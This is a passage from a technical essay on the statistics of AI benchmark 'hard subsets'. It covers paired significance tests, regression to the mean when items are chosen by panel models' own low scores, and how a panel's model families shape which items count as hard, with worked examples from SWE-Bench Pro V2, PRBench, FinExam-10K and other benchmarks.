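Tasks that both systems solve, or that both fail, drop out of a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test, but only about 8 in a paired one.

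On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 with two other scaffolds, and it solved 616 of the 642 tasks with Pi and 627 with OpenCode. The difference is not significant in an unpaired test ($z$ = 1.7, p = 0.08). But Kimi K3 solved 6 tasks only with Pi and 17 only with OpenCode, and the exact paired test that Dan and colleagues used gives p = 0.03.

The published percentages limit the possible values of $b$ and $c$ for the two pairs in the table, but don't determine them. Kimi K3 fails six Hard tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol fails nine. The best case for Kimi K3 is that GPT-5.6-Sol failed all of the same six, which makes $b$ 3 and $c$ 0. With numbers this small, an exact test is safer than the formula, and it gives a p-value of 0.25. So the Hard split cannot separate these two systems on one run each, whatever the task-by-task results are. The ranges in the last column don't overlap within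 either pair, so however the failures coincide, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol are easier to tell apart on the full set, while GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are easier to tell apart on Hard.

The same reasoning applies to the top systems, where developers most want more separation. Claude Opus 5 fails 4 of the 642 tasks and Kimi K3 fails 16. Even if they share no failures, which is the worst case for the test, the exact p-value is 0.01. On Hard they fail 1 and 6 tasks, and the p-value cannot be lower than 0.06. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that Hard does not separate the top four systems, but the full set does separate two of them, even though it looks saturated.

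An item that both systems solve counts toward neither $b$ nor $c$, so removing it widens the gap in percentage points but leaves the paired test unchanged. The benefit of removing such items is the money saved by not running them.

### Different tasks, different order

A hard subset can also reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 solves 15 more of the Hard tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 26 fewer of the other 591. Both differences are much larger than chance would explain (the unpaired $z$ is 3.6 on Hard and 3.8 on the rest), so the two parts of the benchmark do not measure quite the same thing. Speed may be a factor, since each system had 50 minutes per task and 13 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 33 failures were runs that reached that limit.

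The scaffold also matters more on Hard. Inkling, an open-weight model, solves between 84.1% and 91.6% of the full set depending on which of three scaffolds it uses. On Hard it solves 21, 29 or 32 of the 51 tasks, a range of about 22 percentage points. GLM-5.3 hardly changes, solving 43 or 44. A wide gap between two systems on Hard may therefore come from their scaffolds rather than their models.

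*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their rankings of systems would hold up on new tasks. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. The benchmarks used too few scaffolds, so even an unlimited supply of similar tasks, including hard ones, would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10.

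### Ranking without hard items

A developer who only wants to rank models cheaply doesn't need to select tasks by difficulty. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) test how well models work in teams, using 240 tasks in eight categories. For users who want a cheaper test, they chose five tasks from each category, adding at each step the task that best reproduced the category's full score. The resulting 40-task set needs 17% of the runs.

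Across 25 model configurations, the ranking on the 40 tasks matched the full ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.94, which means that about 97% of pairs of configurations were in the same order in both. This figure is somewhat inflated because the same results had guided the choice of tasks. When Wu and colleagues chose the tasks using half of the configurations and tested them on the other half, tau was 0.89. Random sets with five tasks per category reached 0.88, so the careful selection barely improved the match with the full ranking.

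Random selection also works well for estimating the full score. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random tenth of the items differed from the full score by 3.2 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the best selection method. Random sets do occasionally give large errors. Models resemble one another, so an unlucky draw of easy or hard items shifts all their scores in the same direction. Choosing a hard subset deliberately creates such a shift, so its scores can't be used to estimate the full score.

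Ndzomga tested the hardest items directly. The data came from eight agent benchmarks, and each method had to choose the same number of tasks using the results of some agents and then rank agents that had played no part in the choice. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was:

| Tasks kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pass rate between 30% and 70% | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.82 |
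| Hardest | 0.64 |

This is because an item nearly everyone fails is as uninformative as one nearly everyone solves. In the Rasch model, the information one answer gives about ability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 when $p$ is 10% or 90%, and 0.02 when $p$ is 2% or 98%. The easiest tasks did well in this test partly because several of the benchmarks were so hard that even their easiest tasks had middling pass rates.

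The test behind this evidence rewards agreement with the full ranking, so it favors subsets that resemble the full benchmark. For a developer who wants to know which systems can do the most difficult tasks, a different ranking may be correct. That ranking would still have to be repeatable, and it usually isn't on items that almost every model fails.

The formula also shows when selecting hard items helps. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the average system solves 96% of the other 591 tasks and 80% of the Hard ones. Treating the tasks within each part as equally difficult, one Hard task carries about 0.16 units of information and one of the others about 0.04. Each Hard task is then worth roughly four of the others, although the 591 others still carry nearly three times as much information in total. On PRBench's finance items, GPT-5 Pro's 0.39 on Hard and 0.63 on the standard part are about equally far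 from one half, so the Hard items are probably no more informative about models at its level. (With partial credit, the formula is only a rough guide.)

### Where a hard subset is useful

A hard subset is best used as a cheap test that a team runs many times. Dan and colleagues spent about $2.90 per task on the systems that use Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. At that average, all 642 tasks cost roughly $1,860 and the 51 Hard ones $150. The Hard tasks probably cost more than that, because systems fail them more often and, in the paper's comparison of scaffolds, a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical solved one. Even so, a team could run Hard several times for the price of one full run.

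Repeated runs would remove much of the uncertainty in the comparisons above. A model often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, and Wang found that in paired comparisons this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. In the HumanEval example, averaging over many answers to each question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of the 51 tasks, so the comparison would be precise for those tasks but less reliable for similar ones.

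A small set is also short enough for people to read the failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 fails 24 of the Hard tasks, and an engineer could read every failed attempt to see what went wrong. Wang argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each question will have to yield more information than a pass or a fail. The exception is a task so hard that a single success is remarkable, such as an important open problem in mathematics, where a sample of one would be acceptable.

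## Why selecting low scores pushes the same models' scores down

GPT-5 Pro scores 12 points lower on PRBench's Hard finance items than on the full finance set. Much of a drop like this reflects real difficulty, because some questions are harder for nearly every model. But part of it affects only the models whose scores were used to select the items. An equally good model outside that panel would score higher on the same items, and the panel models would usually score a little higher if tested again.

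A measured score depends partly on luck. A model sometimes fails a question that it usually gets right, and sorting items by score puts these unlucky items near the bottom with the hard ones. On a second measurement, the hard items are still hard, but most of the bad luck doesn't repeat, so their average score rises. Items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

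### Items that differ only by luck

In the simplest case, every item is equally difficult. Suppose a benchmark has 3,200 items, five models each have an independent 50% chance of passing each item, and an item counts as Hard if at most one model passes it. The five models can produce 32 equally likely patterns of passes and failures. One pattern has no passes and five have exactly one, so about 100 items will have no passes and 500 will have one. On these 600 Hard items, the five models pass 500 of 3,000 attempts, or 16.7%, compared with about 50% on the full benchmark.

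An outside model with the same ability would score 50% on these 600 items, and so would the panel if retested. The selection causes the whole 33-point gap. Someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the outside model was three times as good as the panel models.

### Items that also differ in difficulty

Real benchmarks do contain harder and easier items. Suppose the five models pass half of the items with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4, so they average 60% overall. This time an item is Hard if at most two models pass it. For an item with pass probability $p$, the chance of this is

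$$P(\text{Hard}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k},$$

which is 5.8% for the easier items and 68.3% for the harder ones.

| | Easier items | Harder items | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| Chance of being labeled Hard | 5.8% | 68.3% | 37.0% of all items |
| Share of the hard subset | 7.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Panel's score on those labeled Hard | 37.6% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
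| Outside model's score on the same items | 80% | 40% | 43.1% |

The rule works fairly well here, since 92% of the items it selects are harder. Even so, the panel scores 28.6% on the subset, while an equally able model outside the panel scores 43.1%. Of the panel's 31.4-point drop from 60%, 16.9 points come from difficulty and the other 14.5 from selecting items on which the panel scored low by chance. A sixth model with the same abilities, released next year, would therefore appear to be 14.5 points better.

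Most of the 14.5 points come from harder items that the rule correctly labeled Hard. The panel passes 40% of all the harder items but only 27.8% of those labeled Hard, because the rule leaves out the ones on which three or more models happened to succeed.

### A formula for the drop

The same reasoning gives an estimate for any panel size and cut-off. Write model $m$'s score on item $j$ as

$$x_{mj} = \mu_m + d_j + e_{mj}.$$

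Here $\mu_m$ is the model's average over the benchmark, and $d_j$ is the shared difficulty of the item, which raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The model's own deviation, $e_{mj}$, includes chance variation and any strength or weakness that the other models don't share. The calculation assumes that different models' deviations are unrelated, which is often untrue of models from the same family (see the section on the choice of models).

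Let $s_j$ be the item mean, and suppose that the authors keep the lowest fraction $a$ of items. If the item means follow a bell curve, the average of those kept lies $L$ standard deviations below the overall average, where

$$L = \frac{\varphi(z_a)}{a}.$$

The cut is at $z_a$, where the standard normal curve has height $\varphi(z_a)$. $L$ is 0.80 for the lowest half and 1.75 for the lowest tenth.

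The next step is to find how much of this fall a particular model shares. That depends on its covariance with the item mean, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. When an item mean is one point lower, model $m$'s score on that item is lower by $\mathrm{Cov}(x_m, s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$ points on average. Multiplying this by the fall in the item means, $L \times \mathrm{SD}(s)$, gives the model's expected drop:

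$$\text{drop}_m = L \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_m, s)}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}.$$

The covariance has two parts. Shared difficulty is in both the model's score and the item mean, so it contributes its full variance, $\sigma_d^2$. The model's own deviation is also in both, but it makes up only one part in $M$ of the item mean, where $M$ is the panel size, so it contributes $\sigma_e^2/M$. If all the models have equally large deviations, then

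$$\text{drop}_m = \underbrace{L\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}}_{\text{shared difficulty}} + \underbrace{L\,\frac{\sigma_e^2/M}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}}_{\text{self-inclusion}}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(s) = \sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M}}.$$

Only the first term applies to an equally able model that was not used to select the questions. The second term is the amount by which a model's score drops because its own scores were used in the selection, and it is always positive.

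The formula can be checked against the previous example, where $\sigma_d$ is 0.2, $\sigma_e^2$ averages 0.20, and the rule keeps 37% of the items. The formula gives a drop of 14.4 points from self-inclusion, and the exact figure is 14.5. It is less accurate for the drop from shared difficulty, giving 14.4 points when the exact figure is 16.9, because five right-or-wrong answers allow only six possible item means, which don't fit a bell curve well.

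The next table uses a standard deviation of 0.2 for both shared difficulty and the models' own deviations. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from any benchmark. The drops are in points.

| Panel size | Lowest half: shared difficulty | Lowest half: self-inclusion | Lowest tenth: shared difficulty | Lowest tenth: self-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 2.9 | 32.0 | 6.4 |
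| 20 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 34.3 | 1.7 |

With a larger panel, self-inclusion has less effect, but the shared drop is slightly larger because averaging more models identifies hard items more accurately. A stricter cutoff increases both effects.

This effect is small in PRBench because its panel is large and its cut is mild. For 20 models and the lowest-scoring half of items, the table gives 0.8 points. If GPT-5 Pro's 12-point drop in finance is typical of the panel, the finance item means have a standard deviation of about 0.15, which would raise the estimate to 1.1 points. Either way, self-inclusion would explain only about a tenth of the drop.

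The drop is larger when items are graded simply right or wrong, because a single answer then depends more on luck than a rubric score does. With deviations as large as those in the five-model example, using a 20-model panel and keeping the lowest-scoring half of the items would lower each panel model's score by 3.6 points.

### Measured sizes

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the effect on stored results from two benchmarks whose items are scored right or wrong. BigCodeBench is a coding test with 1,140 tasks, and its Hard version keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its successor, MMLU-Pro, dropped the questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li applied these rules with random panels of various sizes, then compared each member's score on the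 items kept using its own panel with its score on the items kept when an outside model replaced it.

Under rules like these, using a model's own answers to select items can never raise its score. Its answers affect the selection only when the other panel members' results put an item exactly at the threshold. Such an item is kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model passes it. Replacing the model on the panel with another can therefore only remove some of its failures from the subset and bring back some of its passes. Li proves this for any panel, threshold and set of items, provided that the same answers are used for selection and scoring.

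On BigCodeBench, being in the panel used to select the hard subset lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when the panel had 8 models and by 0.39 points when it had 96. The drop multiplied by the panel size $M$ stayed between 32 and 38 points for every panel from 4 to 96 models, so the drop was close to proportional to $1/M$, as in the formula. A panel the size of PRBench's would lower each member's score on BigCodeBench by between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

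The drop in scores was larger on MMLU, at 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64, and it shrank more slowly than $1/M$. This may be because the models' own deviations average out as the panel grows, which reduces $\mathrm{SD}(s)$ in the formula and partly offsets the division by $M$. The offset is largest when the models' own deviations are large compared with the shared differences in difficulty.

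These are averages over many models, and a single panel can treat its members very unequally. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, wrote 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan with the help of a language model and put them to a panel of seven models. They published the 1,696 questions that at least one model answered incorrectly. To test the selection, they also repeated it without each model in turn and scored that model on the questions chosen by the other six. They give both scores for six of the seven:

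| Model | All 2,665 | Chosen by the other six | Published 1,696 | Cost, points | Questions only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 | 74 |
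| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 | 191 |

The last column, which follows from the sizes of the two selections, shows where the drop in scores comes from. The published set contains 191 questions that every model in the panel except Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly. They were included only because Llama failed them, so it scores zero on all of them. Without them, it would have the same number of correct answers out of 1,505 questions instead of 1,696. Only 17 questions were included because Mistral-Large alone failed them. The rule therefore lowers Llama's score by about seven times as many points as Mistral-Large's, which makes the gap between the two models look wider.

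Huang and colleagues also ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model outside the panel. It scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B, but the two tied at 59.0% on the published set. They take the tie as a sign that the selection preserved the ranking. But gemma-4-31B was on the panel and lost 2.3 points to self-inclusion, which would be enough to erase its lead. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

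When the panel is a single model, that model's own deviation counts fully in the selection. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter that removes legal multiple-choice questions a model can answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, scored only 20.4% on the remaining items. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden. The 31-point gap can't be attributed to self-inclusion alone, because GPT-5.6 is also a stronger model and may be better at guessing from the options.

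### What changes on a second run

A model's own deviation combines luck, which changes from run to run, with lasting weaknesses specific to that model. If a developer freezes a hard subset and reruns a panel model on it, the original luck goes away but the weaknesses remain. A model outside the panel has neither that luck nor the same set of weaknesses.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this luck in *Phantom Gains*. They wanted mathematics problems of middling difficulty for one model, Qwen3-8B, so they sampled eight answers to each of 10,999 problems. From the problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, they kept the 1,163 closest to 50%. The average solve rate on these problems was 52.2% in the eight samples used for selection and 55.2% in 128 fresh samples from the same, unchanged model.

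The rate went up because most problems of this kind are easy for Qwen3-8B, which solves about 83% of a sample from the same collection. A problem with a middling score after eight attempts is therefore more often an easy one with some bad luck than a hard one with some good luck. The shift was only three points because the two kinds of luck partly cancel in a middle band, and eight attempts had already averaged out some of the luck. It could be larger for a hard subset, because the items come from the bottom, where bad luck is more common, and the panel models may have answered each item only once.

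The same model can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Xu and colleagues also tested the unchanged model twice at temperature zero, which is supposed to give the same answer every time. The verdict changed on 18.9% of the 1,163 middling problems, and on 7.5% of a more ordinary set of 200. They traced most of this to how servers batch requests. In a separate test on the 200 problems, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

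A model's scores also regress toward the mean on problems it has never solved. On the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model failed 25 problems on all of 128 attempts each. In another 128 attempts per problem, it solved 7 of the 25 once each. A count of unsolved problems would therefore drop by more than a quarter with no change in the model. The average score on the 25 problems rose only from 0 to 0.2% (7 successes in 3,200 attempts), because with so many attempts per problem, luck has little effect on the scores used for selection.

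Lasting weaknesses are harder to isolate, but Li estimated their effect using BigCodeBench, which presents its tasks in two prompt formats. Li selected tasks using a panel's answers in one format, then scored the panel's members on their answers in the other. With eight-model panels, members lost 1.24 points in the unused format, compared with 4.05 points in the format used for selection. Across panel sizes, the loss in the unused format was about a third of the loss in the other. So roughly a third of the self-inclusion effect comes from weaknesses that persist when the prompt changes, and the rest is specific to one format or one run.

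### Scores below guessing

Models score worse than random guessing on some hard subsets. Lin and colleagues identified 372 Hard questions in FinExam-10K that still have all the text and tables needed to answer them. Of these, 241 have three options and 131 have four, so random guessing would score 30.4%. Fourteen of the 17 models scored less than that. GPT-OSS-120B, which answers 76% of the whole benchmark correctly, scored 5.7%.

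The selection itself accounts for part of the low scores. The cut-off for Hard is a group-balanced mean of one third, which is the guessing rate for a question with three options. The panel's group-balanced mean therefore can't beat guessing on any of the 241 three-option questions in Hard, whatever they are about. The 17 models tested on the frozen Hard set were also used to select it, so each model's own answers helped choose the questions.

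If 17 independent random guessers replaced the models and the same selection rule were applied, they would score 24.3% on the three-option questions labeled Hard and 20.8% on the four-option ones. With the actual mix of questions, this averages 23.1%, about 7 points below the guessing rate. The real models average 18.5%, although three score above the guessing rate and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 54.6%. Selection for bad luck can therefore explain why scores fall somewhat below the guessing rate, but not why so many models score 6% to 15%.

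For the full Hard set, including the questions with missing context, Lin and colleagues also report each model's score on a version chosen without that model's answers, which removes self-inclusion. Independent guessers would score about 32% on this version, because their own luck would no longer affect which questions were chosen. The 17 models average 20.5%, and only one scores above 32%. The remaining shortfall of about 11 points must come from something the models share.

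The models tend to choose the same wrong option. On the typical context-complete Hard question, 92% of the wrong answers went to a single option, compared with the 61% expected if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On 148 of the 369 questions with at least one wrong answer, every model that was wrong chose the same option. Selecting questions by score could not have produced this pattern, because the score depends only on whether an answer is right, not on which wrong option a model chose. Lin and colleagues point out that examiners deliberately write wrong options around plausible mistakes, so the models may agree without having the same internal flaw. A wrong answer key would also produce this pattern, which the section on faulty items discusses.

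Selecting low scores helps concentrate questions that have a tempting wrong option. If most models on the panel choose that option, the question's mean score drops and the question goes into the hard subset. The same applies to answering habits unrelated to finance. Option A is the correct answer to 29.9% of all questions in FinExam-10K but to 35.2% of the context-complete Hard ones, where the models choose it only 27.5% of the time. If the models tend to avoid A, questions whose answer is A will look harder than they are and will be overrepresented in the subset.

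### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this problem *double dipping* or circular analysis, and Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned about it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes it as using the same data first to define what to test and then to test it. In the paper's example, researchers measure how fast neurons fire before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and the groups now seem to respond differently. But a neuron that fired slowly in the first measurement partly by chance will tend to fire faster in the second, even if the treatment does nothing.

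The neurons in the slow group correspond to the items in a hard subset, and the second measurement corresponds to a new run or an outside model. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes another practice that the selection in FinExam-10K resembles. Researchers search a large dataset for a place where something seems to be happening, then run their statistics only on that part. Li classes scoring models on items chosen with those models' own answers as a form of circular analysis.

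In neuroscience, double dipping usually exaggerates the effect researchers hope to find, so reviewers have a reason to be suspicious. In a benchmark, it lowers the scores of the panel of models used to select the questions, which can look like caution. But it also exaggerates the headroom and, once outside models are tested, their lead over the panel.

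## How the choice of models shapes the subset

An item's average score measures how difficult it is for the models tested. A benchmark team that tests different models will therefore get a different hard subset, and sometimes a different leader. The choice also affects models whose scores weren't used to select the items. A model that shares the tested models' weaknesses will do worse on the subset than an equally good model with different weaknesses.

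### Filtering with one model at a time

The main experiment on this is in Phang, Chen and colleagues' *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which used each of 18 language models in turn to pick out the difficult items in four datasets. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

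The filter was a version of AFLite, an algorithm that removes items whose answers are easy to predict from a model's internal representations. It works like this:

1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the dataset's training data, then record its internal representation of every item, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answers from those numbers, each on a different random sample of the training items.
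3. Remove every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers get right.
4. Remove the easiest training items as well, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until few are left to remove.

Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. They trained the tested models separately from the models used for filtering, so no model was scored on the same answers that were used to choose the items. If a model did especially badly on a set filtered with its own base model, the cause therefore had to be something the two separately trained copies shared.

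Stronger filtering models generally produced sets that were harder for all models. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the set filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models still scored far above guessing.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. This may mean that filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models, but Phang and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. If the filter were as capable as the tested models, they would all be guessing on the remaining examples, and the ranking would be random.

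When the filter and the tested model had the same base model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved weak models up as well as strong models down.

The same pattern appears in ANLI, a dataset whose items people wrote to fool a particular model. In its second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored around chance on these items, but a separately trained copy of RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Phang and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence because they could check only two base models.

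They suggest filtering with a diverse group of models instead of one, so that the filter doesn't lower one model's score far more than the others', but they didn't test the idea. It would cost far more to run, and they don't expect it to stop the filter from favoring items that human annotators disagree about, a problem the next section covers. Benchmarks such as PRBench already use a mixed panel, and how well that works depends on which models are in it.

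### When one family fills the panel

Take the invented models A, B and C again, with their scores on six items. The benchmark team now adds three more models from B's family, which have much the same strengths and weaknesses as B:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
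| Model C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model B2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model B3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model B4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Item mean, A to C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Item mean, all six | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

With three models on the panel, the lowest-scoring half consists of items 2, 4 and 5, and B leads A on them by 0.37 to 0.30. With six models, item 3 replaces item 2, and A leads B by 0.47 to 0.30, even though neither model's answers have changed.

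B's family is good at item 2 and bad at item 3, and it now supplies four of the six scores in each item mean. This puts the family at a disadvantage, because the more models a team tests from one company, the more the Hard subset consists of items that company's models do badly on.

One remedy is to average the four related models first, so that each family gets a third of the weight. This brings back items 2, 4 and 5, and B leads again. This weighting isn't neutral either, since item 2 is on the list mainly because of A's low score.

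Relatives matter on larger panels too. The earlier formula for self-inclusion assumed that different models' deviations are unrelated. Suppose instead that $f$ of the $M$ panel models are relatives of a new outside model, and that their deviations have a correlation of $\rho$ with its own. Then, on top of the drop from shared difficulty, the new model loses

$$L\,\frac{f\rho\,\sigma_e^2/M}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}.$$

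Suppose a panel of 20 models includes five from one family, with a correlation of 0.5 between relatives and the other illustrative inputs unchanged. If the team keeps the half of the items with the lowest average scores, a new model from that family loses 1.9 points even though it was not on the panel. A panel model with no relatives loses only 0.8 points, through self-inclusion.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 partly avoids this problem because its two-of-five rule counts families, not models, so a company doesn't gain influence over the selection by having more models. But if Google's was one of the five families, some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 31-point deficit to GPT-6-Astra on that split could come from tasks selected partly on the results of other Gemini models.

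### A weak filter and strong models

The models in the 2021 experiment were small and trained for one task at a time, so the results may not carry over to current systems. Evidence from recent benchmarks is less controlled and mixed.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the errors in a chain of medical reasoning. The model reads a question and a series of steps and marks each step as right or wrong. The score combines how well the model identifies the wrong steps with how well it identifies the right ones.

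Their Hard Subset has 700 of the 6,500 test questions. A question qualified only if GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got it wrong in all eight attempts, each wrong step contained only one type of error, and the errors left the final answer unchanged. The team then used a formula to score the severity of the errors and took the 700 qualifying questions with the lowest scores.

None of this made the questions much harder for the nine frontier models that the team tested. They lost 1.5 points on average:

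| Model | Full test | Hard Subset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 72.8 | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6 | 72.5 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 72.0 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 60.1 | −3.5 |

Zheng and colleagues accordingly call the subset a "model-dependent stress test" and not a uniformly harder split. (The other three models, which aren't in the table, lost about a point each.)

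The small drop is more likely due to a difference in tasks than to luck. GPT-4o-mini had to answer the medical question, while the frontier models had to check someone else's reasoning about it. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than they are, so a question it can't answer may be of ordinary difficulty for them. Luck can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o-mini had to fail eight times out of eight.

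The results are weak evidence of a family effect. The two OpenAI models lost 2.4 points on average, and the other seven lost about 1.3. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, and two models are too few to show whether the effect is real.

### Tuning against two strong models

The difficulty of BIG-Bench Extra Hard did carry over to other models. Kazemi and colleagues revised each of the 23 tasks until two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, both scored below 70% on it. They did not select items from a finished list.

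Most of the other models Kazemi and colleagues tested never reached 70% on any task. This isn't very informative, because many of them were weaker than the reasoning model used for tuning. The two strong reasoning models from other companies are a better test. DeepSeek R1 exceeded 70% on three tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini did so on five, according to the published score table, although the figure in the paper's text is four. Most of the tasks were therefore hard for these models too, as Kazemi and colleagues had expected, because companies build reasoning models in similar ways.

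Overall scores are harder to interpret. In the 2025 results, o3-mini scored 44.8%, the Gemini reasoning model 20.2% and DeepSeek R1 6.8%. Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing the models used for tuning with the others may be unfair, so part of o3-mini's lead could come from the tuning. DeepSeek R1 was not used for tuning either, yet it scored the lowest of the three. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which a few very low task scores reduce sharply, and DeepSeek R1 scored zero on two tasks.

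One task shows how a reference model's methods shape a benchmark. The original task asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". The team made the expressions much longer, but a reference model still solved them by writing each one as a line of Python code and working out the result. So the team replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

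Kazemi and colleagues point out that if the reference model hadn't used code, they might have stopped at the longer expressions. The task would then have looked hard but been easy for any model that did use code. A panel's weaknesses can therefore make a subset too easy for other models, as well as unfairly hard for models related to those in the panel.

### Two leaders, two orders of difficulty

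Which tasks are hard can differ widely even between two equally strong models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 100 programming tasks from experienced engineers, choosing tasks that were hard for current frontier models. They ran seven models five times on each task and gave partial credit.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that is not statistically significant. But their scores across the 100 tasks correlate at only 0.42. The two models' scores differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six.

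Random variation between runs explains little of the low correlation. Each task score is an average of five runs, and correcting for the remaining variation would raise the correlation only to about 0.45. The selection probably explains more, because it removed easy tasks that both models would have solved. Keeping those tasks would have made the two sets of scores look more alike.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far scores would fall if a team kept only the harder half of these tasks. The confidence intervals imply that task scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 28 for GPT-6 Astra. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model's average score falls by 0.80 standard deviations on the half of the tasks where it does worst. On those same tasks, the other model's average falls by about 0.34 of its own standard deviations (0.42 × 0.80).

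| Tasks kept | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 67 | 64 |
| Half where GPT-6 Astra scores lowest | 59 | 41 |
| Half where Claude Opus 5.5 scores lowest | 48 | 54 |
| Half where their average is lowest | 52 | 44 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by about 18 points when GPT-6 Astra's scores define "hard", and trails it by about 6 when Claude Opus 5.5's own scores do. Choosing tasks by the average of the two models' scores still favors Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's scores vary more from task to task, so they have more influence on which tasks fall in the lower half, and its score drops more than Claude Opus 5.5's on that subset.

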